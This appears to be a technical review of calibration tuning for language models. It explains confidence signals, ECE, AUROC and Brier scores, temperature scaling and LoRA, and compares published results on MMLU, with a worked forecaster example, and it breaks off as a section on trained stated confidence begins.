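# Calibration tuning of language models with LoRA: what it changes, what it costs, and whether it weakens the ranking of right answers above wrong ones

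## Calibration, ranking and low-rank adapters

A language model that answers a question can also give a number for how likely the answer is to be correct. That number, between 0 and 1, is its confidence. A model is well calibrated when confidence agrees with frequency, so that about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote perfect calibration as

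$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition has to hold at every value of $p$, which no finite test set can confirm, so researchers estimate how far a model departs from it.

Calibration tuning fine-tunes a model (trains an already trained model further) to shrink this departure. The training data are usually the model's own answers, each graded right or wrong, or a set of target confidences. Most of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

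Calibration tuning is needed partly because of the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains on people's ratings of outputs) make calibration worse, even where accuracy improves. However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and found the Qwen3 models better calibrated after the later training than before it. The prompts in that study asked for some brief reasoning before the answer, which may explain part of the disagreement. Sanz-Guerrero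 and von der Wense also looked for calibration results in developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

### Where confidence can be read

"The model's confidence" is ambiguous because it can be measured in several ways. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) compared three, and most later work uses one or more of them.

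The first is the probability of the answer's own tokens. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so a whole answer $y$ of length $L$ to a question $x$ has probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so people often use $p(y \mid x)^{1/L}$ instead, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $L$ tokens. For lettered multiple-choice questions, it is simpler to take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and normalise them to sum to one. None of these methods requires training.

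Probability is harder to interpret as confidence in free-text answers, because the model assigns it to a string of words rather than to the claim those words express. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim itself is nearly certain. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* by adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would give the two options equal probability, so each would look less likely than the original did alone. In their tests on LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, maximum token probability did well on multiple-choice questions and improved with the strength of the model. The length-normalised version was generally a poor guide to correctness when the options were removed.

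P(True) avoids the paraphrase problem by asking a second question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question together with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "True". When the two probabilities do not add up to one, the usual fix is to normalise:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}.$$

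An answer can be worded in many ways, but a single token is enough to express a judgement about it. Without worked examples in the prompt, even the largest model in the study (52 billion parameters) was poorly calibrated when judging its own samples, typically giving values close to 0.5. Adding examples fixed much of this, mainly by improving calibration. It did less to improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

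Stated confidence is the number the model writes out as text, such as "Confidence: 61%". It needs no access to probabilities, so it works through any chat interface. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for the versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude at the time, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probability, often with about half the calibration error. However, Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared the two on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in 16 African languages and English, and found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in the African languages, though not in English. Stated confidence can also be coarse. Lin and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuned GPT-3 would only write percentages that had appeared in its training data.

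Other signals of confidence include hedging words and the agreement between several sampled answers. The same model can be well calibrated on one signal but not on another, so a result about "confidence" means little unless we know which signal the researchers measured.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

Every measure below uses a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each answer $i$. The label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For multiple choice, short answers and code, the label comes from an answer key or unit tests. Open-ended answers need a grader. Kapoor and colleagues used a stronger language model, after checking its grades against human ones.

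The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

A lower ECE is better. Its value depends somewhat on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with an equal number of predictions in each, so small differences in ECE between papers should not carry much weight.

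ECE is silent about whether confidence can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That ability is discrimination, or ranking, and its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler meaning. Take one correct and one incorrect answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting half. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, write it as a sum over all such pairs. With $C$ for the set of correct answers and $I$ for the incorrect ones,

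$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|I|} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in I} \left[ \mathbf{1}\{\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{p}_i = \hat{p}_j\} \right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

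A lower Brier score is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. Calibration and discrimination both affect the score, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) gives the standard decomposition into a term for each plus a constant.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. This takes one line to check. If the true probability is $q$ and the confidence is $p$, the expected penalty is

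$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, and it vanishes at $p = q$. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, has the same property, so both are natural losses for calibration tuning. ECE lacks this property because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer can push ECE towards zero.

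Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and two forecasters each assign a confidence to every answer. Forecaster A always assigns 0.6. Forecaster B assigns 0.9 to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, 15 of which are right.

Both have an ECE of zero because confidence equals accuracy in A's only bin (0.6) and in each of B's two bins. A's confidence can't help a user decide which answers to double-check, since it is the same for every answer. A user who accepts only the answers B gives 0.9 confidence cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 40% to 10%.

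AUROC detects this. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. For A, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. For B, the correct answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, the two tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, and the incorrect answer has higher confidence in the remaining 75. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125.

The Brier score also distinguishes A from B. A scores 0.4² on each correct answer and 0.6² on each incorrect one, for an average of 0.24. B averages 0.09 on the confident half and 0.21 on the other half, or 0.15 overall.

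A is an extreme case, but milder versions occur in real models. Tao and colleagues concluded from their 80 models that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. When a paper reports only ECE, readers therefore cannot tell whether its method produced something more like A or B.

### What rescaling can and cannot do

The standard cheap repair for bad calibration is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ first:

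$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even spread, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The option with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. One chooses $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea back to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox and shows that this is an easy convex problem in one variable. It also notes that if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the best temperature is zero and all the confidences go to 1.

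Temperature scaling works surprisingly well for a correction that adjusts only one number. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF-trained language model on three evaluations.

A third forecaster, C, illustrates the effect on ranking. C has the same information as B but exaggerates, doubling B's log-odds, so B's 0.9 becomes 0.988 and B's 0.3 becomes 0.155.

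| Forecaster | Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 always | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.988 or 0.155 | 0.116 | 0.8125 | 0.164 |

C is badly calibrated and ranks exactly as well as B. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the log-odds and turns C back into B. No temperature will turn A into B. (C also shows why bins matter. Put all 100 answers into a single bin and C's ECE drops to 0.03, because the errors in the two halves nearly cancel.)

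If $g$ is any strictly increasing function, replacing every confidence $\hat{p}_i$ with $g(\hat{p}_i)$ leaves AUROC unchanged. Song and colleagues spell out the proof, which needs only the pairwise formula. For any correct answer $i$ and incorrect answer $j$, $g(\hat{p}_i) > g(\hat{p}_j)$ exactly when $\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j$, and the two are equal exactly when they were equal before, so every term in the sum stays the same. ECE and the Brier score depend on the actual values, so they can rise or fall.

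Grimbly reports that on AfriMMLU, token probability had an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. If a model answers only the questions it is most confident about, it can answer at most 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate. Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but also adds a constant, lowered the ECE in these languages but did not change that share.

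The result covers one score and one strictly increasing function. There are three ways to step outside it, and each can muddy a comparison:

- **Ties.** A function that is flat in places merges different confidences and can change AUROC. Turning B's two values into a single 0.6 produces Forecaster A. Some popular recalibration methods, such as isotonic regression, are step functions and do a mild version of this.
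- **More than two options.** Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, but it need not keep the order of the top probabilities across questions. Take one question with probabilities 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 and another with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. At $T = 2$ the top values become 0.49 and 0.46, and the two questions have swapped places. With P(True) there are only two options and this cannot happen.
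- **Different corrections for different groups.** If maths questions get one correction and history questions another, the ranking within each subject survives but the ranking over the pooled questions can change.

Apart from these exceptions, better ranking requires information beyond the old score. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on statistical inference from proxy measurements, concludes that fixing a score that ranks badly takes retraining, new features or a different model, and that adjusting the score afterwards won't work. Manokhin reaches a similar conclusion after comparing 21 classifiers, none of them language models, on tabular data. So if a tuned model's AUROC rises clearly on a single benchmark, the new confidence probably reflects something about the questions or answers that the old one missed. If only its ECE falls, temperature scaling with a single temperature might have achieved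 the same result.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping each original matrix $W$ frozen and learning a correction of restricted form. For an input vector $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ computes $r$ numbers from the input, and $B$ converts them into an adjustment to the output. With $r = 8$ and a 4096-by-4096 matrix, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

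Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model is initially unchanged. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. For calibration tuning, Kapoor and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$, which multiplies the correction by four.

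Using LoRA also involves choosing which matrices get adapters. A standard transformer layer has four matrices in its attention part (query, key, value and output) and two in its feed-forward part. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the rest for simplicity. In one of their main GPT-3 set-ups, they adapted just the query and value matrices. The method works for any of these matrices, and many later users adapt the feed-forward ones as well. LoRA results in two papers may therefore come from training quite different parts of the model.

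After training, one can add the correction to $W$ permanently, so that the model runs as fast as before, or keep it separate and switch it on and off. Keeping it separate is useful for calibration, because the original model can write the answer and the adapter need only be on when the confidence is read.

LoRA fixes the form of the weight update but leaves the training objective open. It is also much more flexible than temperature scaling. An adapter changes the model's internal activations, so it can reorder confidences as well as rescale them, which can improve or worsen the ranking.

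Researchers disagree about what the training does with that freedom. Kapoor and colleagues argue that models must be taught to judge their answers, and report gains in both ECE and AUROC. Others hold that the signal is already in the model and training only brings it out. Work such as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) treats the adapter weights themselves as uncertain. These views differ on whether tuning improves the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, leaves it unchanged, or worsens it in exchange for a lower ECE.

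## Teaching a model to judge its own answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues named the method in *Calibration-Tuning*, a March 2024 workshop paper in which they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models to predict whether their own answers were correct. Kapoor and colleagues expanded this work into *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, presented at NeurIPS later that year, and added Mistral 7B. They argue that prompting a model for its confidence does not work well enough, but training it on a modest number of graded answers does. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and other groups have tried the same kind of training on some of the newer models, with mixed results.

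### The case against prompting alone

Kapoor and colleagues expected little from prompting because a language model learns to imitate human writing. Most people are badly calibrated on subjects they don't know well, and experts wrote only part of the training text, so even a perfect imitator would pick up the miscalibration. The researchers grant that later training such as RLHF could penalise bad calibration, but that would be close to their own proposal, fine-tuning on graded data.

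The researchers tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, after removing the answer options. LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models answered in their own words, and the researchers recorded P(True) and a stated confidence for each answer. Models that got more questions right did not have a lower ECE. AUROC rose a little with accuracy, but the best prompted model ranked its answers far less well than LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the fine-tuned models. When a reply contained no readable probability, the researchers recorded 0.5, which may be unfair to prompting because it penalises small models for following instructions poorly.

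*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports that, among newer models on MMLU-Pro, the ECE of stated confidence falls steeply as models improve. This seems at first to contradict Kapoor and colleagues. The last column of the table is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 57.3% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6% | 28.5% | 86.1% |
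| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 44.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.6% | 23.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 70.9% | 25.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 85.6% | 12.6% | 98.2% |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. On that assumption, the Qwen models' average stated confidence is about 94% to 98%, whether they get half the questions right or nearly all of them. Their ECE falls mainly because their accuracy rises while their confidence hardly changes. The paper's own adjustment for accuracy supports this for Qwen2.5, where it reduces the ECE gap between the two sizes from 21.8 points to 3 or less. For the two Llama models, at least half of the gap remains, so the larger one seems to be better calibrated even after accounting for accuracy.

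These figures support the complaint about stated confidence for models one or two generations newer than LLaMA-2. They measure only calibration, so prompting could still be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### From graded answers to a confidence

Kapoor and colleagues based their training recipe on two earlier papers. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the true-or-false question behind P(True) and also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Lin and colleagues turned confidence into a text-completion task by fine-tuning GPT-3 on graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues combined the true-or-false question with training on grades, added a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original, and compared several versions of the method.

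The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers each question by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token.
2. A grader labels the answer correct or incorrect.
3. The question and answer go back into the model, followed by "Is the proposed answer correct?" and two options, (i) no and (ii) yes. Training raises the probability of whichever option matches the label.

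The researchers sampled about 20,000 training questions from 16 public datasets covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension and maths. They held out 2,000 examples for temperature scaling. They kept MMLU for testing, so even their main results use questions from a different source than the training data.

For multiple-choice questions, step 2 needs only the answer key. For open-ended questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the right answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers were equivalent. To check this grading, some of them graded LLaMA-2 13B-chat's answers in five MMLU subjects by hand, then compared the model's accuracy under their grades with its accuracy under each automatic method. The average difference was 8.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.5 for GPT-4, and 16.8 for a plain search for the right answer in the model's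 text. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was faster and cheaper than GPT-4.

The gap varies around this average, from 2.3 points in philosophy to 14.8 in anatomy and in maths. The share of wrong labels is at least as large as the gap in accuracy and may be much larger, because opposite errors cancel out. If a grader passes ten bad answers and fails ten good ones, the measured accuracy is still exactly right. GPT-3.5 Turbo also marks the test answers, so a low ECE on open-ended questions partly means that the model's confidence matches GPT-3.5 Turbo's marking.

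For step 3, write $Q$ for the question with its prompt, $\hat{A}$ for the model's answer, $U$ for the added query and $C$ for the option that matches the grade. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(C \mid Q, \hat{A}, U),$$

with the probabilities of "i" and "ii" normalised as for P(True). This is cross-entropy with two classes, and so a proper scoring rule. After training, the confidence is the probability of "ii".

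The LoRA settings were ordinary, with rank 8, $\alpha = 32$ and a dropout rate of 0.1. The frozen weights were stored in 8-bit precision to save memory. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, or 320,000 examples in total, so it went through each graded answer about 16 times. This took one to three GPU-days.

The tuned model can judge the original model's answers or write the answers as well. Kapoor and colleagues compared these two arrangements in the workshop paper, using LLaMA-2 7B on multiple-choice MMLU. When the original model answered and the tuned one only judged, accuracy was 49.3% and ECE was 12.1%. When the tuned model did both, accuracy fell to 47.0% and ECE rose to 13.6%. It makes sense that the adapter did slightly worse at judging a changed model's answers, since it had learned to judge the original model's. The researchers therefore kept the two roles separate.

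They also found that calibration tuning worked better on data that had not been used to instruction-tune the model beforehand. Reusing the same datasets raised ECE from 12.1% to 13.2%, probably because a model makes unusually few mistakes on questions it has already trained on, so the adapter learns from an unrepresentative set of errors.

### Frozen features against adapters

Kapoor and colleagues compared three designs in the NeurIPS paper.

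- **Probe.** The language model stays frozen. It reads the question and the proposed answer, and a small neural network turns the activations of its last layer into a probability of correctness.
- **LoRA.** The same small network sits on top, but adapters inside the language model train along with it, so the activations can change to suit the task.
- **LoRA + Prompt.** The separate network goes, and the adapted model answers the "i" or "ii" query in its own vocabulary.

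Comparing Probe with LoRA tests whether the original activations already hold the information needed in a form a small network can use. Comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt tests whether posing the task as a question in words helps.

The probe beat the prompting baselines on multiple-choice MMLU but fell behind on open-ended MMLU, where good results required both the adapters and the worded query. The workshop paper had found a gap on multiple choice too, with an ECE of 20.3% for a classifier on LLaMA-2 7B's frozen last-layer features and 12.1% for calibration tuning. Giving the query to the instruction-tuned model without calibration tuning resulted in an ECE of 15.3%.

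The researchers also trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings of the question and answer. An unrelated model computes these numerical summaries from the text alone, and they contain nothing about what went on inside the model that wrote the answer. The classifiers still did about as well as the probe on open-ended MMLU, so the probe was probably picking up little more than the content of the text.

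This is evidence against one simple probe, a small network that read a single layer, and other ways of reading a frozen model may do better. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) nudged the final activations in the direction that makes each answer token less likely, measured how much the output changed, and trained a classifier with about 22,000 parameters on those measurements. The classifier's AUROC on open-ended MMLU ranged from 0.664 to 0.714 across four newer models. Calibration tuning, which trained several million parameters, ranged from 0.563 to 0.709 in the same study and did better on two of the four models. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) also leaves the model frozen, and trains a head of about 5 million parameters on its attention patterns and activations. Kapoor and colleagues' claim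 that frozen features are typically insufficient therefore seems too broad, although it holds for the probe they tried.

### Keeping the tuned model close to the original

Training on nothing but "i" and "ii" could damage the rest of the model. To prevent this, Kapoor and colleagues added a second term to the loss. Let $p_0$ be the original model's distribution over the next token, and $p_\theta$ the tuned model's. The term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them,

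$$\text{JSD}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_\theta),$$

where $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{m(w)}$ sums over all possible next tokens $w$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it can never exceed $\log 2$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}(\theta) + \kappa \cdot \text{JSD}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

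with $\kappa = 1$ in the workshop paper. The divergence applies only at the answer's tokens, so the adapter remains free to change the probabilities of "i" and "ii".

The more common choice would be the KL divergence between the two models directly, but it is lopsided. $\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$ punishes the tuned model heavily for neglecting any continuation the original considered likely, which encourages it to spread its probability widely. $\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$ lets it settle on one likely continuation and drop the others. The researchers found neither good enough in practice and chose the symmetric version because it performed best. (The paper's table of results labels the term "KL", although the text describes the Jensen-Shannon version.)

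Averaged over six models (LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat or instruct version of each), the effect was:

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the regulariser | 29.9% | 0.702 |
| With the regulariser | 10.8% | 0.716 |

ECE falls by almost two thirds, while AUROC barely changes. The unregularised models resemble Forecaster C from the earlier example, who put the answers in the right order but exaggerated. The drop in ECE is surprising because the regularisation term is meant to protect text generation, and the original model writes the answers anyway. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, though the ablation doesn't test it. An adapter that sees each example 16 times can start to memorise the labels and become overconfident, and a penalty on drifting from the original model would limit this.

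Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, later got a low ECE without such a regulariser. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters with plain cross-entropy in a single pass over about 10,000 graded answers. With a carefully chosen batch size, most of their models had an ECE between 2% and 4% on MMLU before any rescaling. The regulariser therefore seems to fix a problem specific to one training set-up, and a single pass through the data may make it unnecessary.

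### Results on MMLU

The workshop paper reported only calibration and the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgements, so it says less about ranking. Its results for LLaMA-2 7B on multiple-choice MMLU still help to show what fine-tuning achieves beyond rescaling:

| Source of confidence | ECE |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 22.8% |
| Same, with a temperature fitted on the held-out training datasets | 31.0% |
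| Same, with a temperature fitted on MMLU's own training questions | 12.5% |
| The "i"/"ii" query, without calibration tuning | 15.3% |
| The "i"/"ii" query, with calibration tuning | 12.1% |

A single temperature did almost as well as calibration tuning when the researchers fitted it on questions from the same benchmark, but it made calibration worse when they fitted it on other datasets. Calibration tuning, by contrast, reached an ECE of 12.1% without seeing any MMLU questions. Its ECE was lower than the untuned query's in only 39 of the 57 subjects.

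The yes-or-no judgements are better evidence that the tuned model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration tuning raised the share of correct judgements from 53.0% to 64.0%. Because the model got about half of the questions right, always judging "no" would have scored about 51%, so the judgements before tuning were hardly better than that.

The NeurIPS paper measured AUROC and compared the three designs with prompting and with a sampling method. In the sampling method, the model had to generate ten extra answers to each question, and another language model picked out those that meant the same as the original answer. The confidence was the matching answers' share of the total length-normalised probability. It depends on how random the sampling is. With no randomness, all ten answers are identical and the confidence is always 1.

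Sampling could give good calibration, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones very poorly. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker fine-tuned designs, but stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Fine-tuning with LoRA + Prompt did well on both calibration and ranking, for multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

Kapoor and colleagues report ECE in this comparison after temperature scaling on the 2,000 held-out examples. A low ECE therefore reflects both the fine-tuning and the temperature scaling, and the chart alone doesn't show how much each contributed. AUROC is more informative because temperature scaling cannot change it here, so any gain must come from the fine-tuning. The AUROC of 0.716 is still modest in absolute terms, since the wrong answer outranks the right one in about 28% of pairs.

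The method needed only about 1,000 graded examples to beat the simpler baselines on open-ended MMLU. The researchers tried between 200 and the full 20,000. More examples kept improving both calibration and ranking, but the gains became smaller after about 5,000. Someone who has to pay experts for grades could reasonably stop there.

The paper also tests the tuned confidence estimates on new question formats, programming problems and other models' answers, and shows those estimates to people in a small user study.

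### The method on newer models

Khanmohammadi and colleagues reran calibration tuning on four models from 2024 and early 2025. They followed the original procedure closely, with the same source datasets and rank, but used GPT-4o-mini to grade open-ended answers. Each cell below gives the result for P(True) without training, then the result after calibration tuning, both averaged over the MMLU subjects.

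| Model | Open-ended AUROC | Open-ended ECE | Multiple-choice AUROC | Multiple-choice ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.462 → 0.709 | 25.9% → 8.8% | 0.492 → 0.628 | 35.9% → 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.526 → 0.693 | 33.9% → 9.4% | 0.512 → 0.648 | 47.0% → 12.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 → 0.682 | 28.0% → 10.8% | 0.493 → 0.565 | 42.1% → 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.571 → 0.563 | 36.3% → 22.9% | 0.521 → 0.516 | 44.0% → 45.2% |

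On open-ended questions, the first three models come close to the 0.716 that Kapoor and colleagues reported for older models, but Qwen2.5 32B does not. Tuning also barely changed its multiple-choice results.

Multiple choice looks weak throughout. Mistral Small is the clearest case. It has a respectable ECE of 8.2% but an AUROC only slightly above chance, which is close to Forecaster A, who gives every answer the same confidence. On MMLU-Pro, which is harder than the training data, the tuned models' AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.573. The training data may be part of the reason for these weak results. Mistral Small got 82% of the multiple-choice training questions right and Qwen2.5 32B got 84%, compared with 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. As models improve, they give fewer wrong answers to an old set of questions, so an adapter has fewer to learn from and can lower its loss a good deal just by reporting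 high confidence everywhere. Harder training questions might fix this.

This study calls for some caution because it promotes a competing method and some of its baselines look odd. For Qwen2.5 14B on open-ended questions, it reports an AUROC of 0.526 for P(True) and 0.565 with temperature scaling, although a temperature cannot change the ranking in this case. It also reports that LoRA training without the regulariser ranked answers at about chance level, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had measured 0.702 without it. I would trust the tuned results more than the size of their gap to the untrained ones.

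Xiao and colleagues report more favourable results. Their models wrote free-form answers, averaging about 200 tokens, to MMLU questions. Training Llama 3 70B with LoRA on its own graded answers raised the AUROC of its P(True) from 0.584 to 0.788 and lowered the ECE from 20.0% to 2.9%.

A stronger model left less room for improvement. The untrained P(True) of Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, had an AUROC of 0.861 and an ECE of 7.4%. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, trained on the larger one's graded answers, reached 0.876 and 2.2%. Tuning the 32B model itself might have helped more, but it had most of its ranking ability without training. Results were similar on Spider, a benchmark that asks for database queries. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, training cut ECE from 35.2% to 2.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.891 to 0.901. In such cases, temperature scaling might have provided most of the benefit.

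In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues also tested an alternative to training that Kapoor and colleagues did not consider. They gave Qwen3 32B five similar questions from the training set with their graded answers, let it reason, and asked for the probability, as a percentage, that a new answer was correct. On answers by Llama 3.1 8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.857 for a Qwen3 8B adapter trained on Llama's answers. But its ECE was much worse (10.3% against 1.7%), and it used a model four times the size and took about 20 times as long per judgement. The method still used graded answers, so the result doesn't refute the view that a model needs them, but it suggests that a strong enough model can get much of their value from the prompt.

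### Judging the question or judging the answer

A model could learn to predict its own mistakes by checking whether the proposed answer fits the question. It could also ignore the answer and learn which subjects it tends to get wrong, for example that it often fails on organic chemistry and rarely on geography. Either method would produce useful confidences and an AUROC above 0.5.

Kapoor and colleagues tried to separate the two by corrupting the training data. They kept each question and its label but replaced the model's answer with a wrong option. A question the model had got right was still labelled "correct", even though the answer shown was now wrong. Because every answer shown was wrong, the adapter could learn to predict the labels only from the questions.

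The resulting model did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. So question difficulty explains much of the result, but not all, and LoRA + Prompt does learn something about how answers relate to questions. However, the corrupted model was trained only on wrong answers and then had to judge a mixture of right and wrong ones. That mismatch alone could have lowered its score, in which case the experiment understates how much question difficulty can explain.

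Xiao and colleagues ran a cleaner version on newer models. They trained one adapter to predict correctness from the question alone and another from the question and the full answer, and tested each on the kind of input it had trained on. These are the AUROCs on MMLU for models that judge themselves:

| Model | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.730 | 0.791 |
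| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |

The question alone accounts for roughly four fifths of the tuned models' performance above chance. The answer adds between 0.04 and 0.08, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5 72B. That model is the most accurate of the larger models on MMLU, so it has the most knowledge to check an answer against.

How much this matters depends on how the confidence is used. Knowing which questions are hard is enough to decide which ones to pass to a human expert, but it doesn't help choose the best of several answers to the same question, because the difficulty is the same for every answer. An AUROC computed over a whole benchmark mixes the ability to recognize hard questions with the ability to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, and most of it can come from the first.

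## Training the confidence a model states

Kapoor and colleagues measure a model's confidence by the probability of one token in a follow-up query that the user never sees. People who use a model through a chat window see only its text. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) argue that the confidence number in that text therefore needs to be accurate. On this view, a model should learn to write a calibrated number beside its answer, without an extra query or access to its internals.

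Training a model to state its confidence requires a target, but nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is right. Researchers can only observe whether it was right. Some methods estimate the probability and train the model to state that estimate. Others score the model's stated confidence against whether the answer was right.

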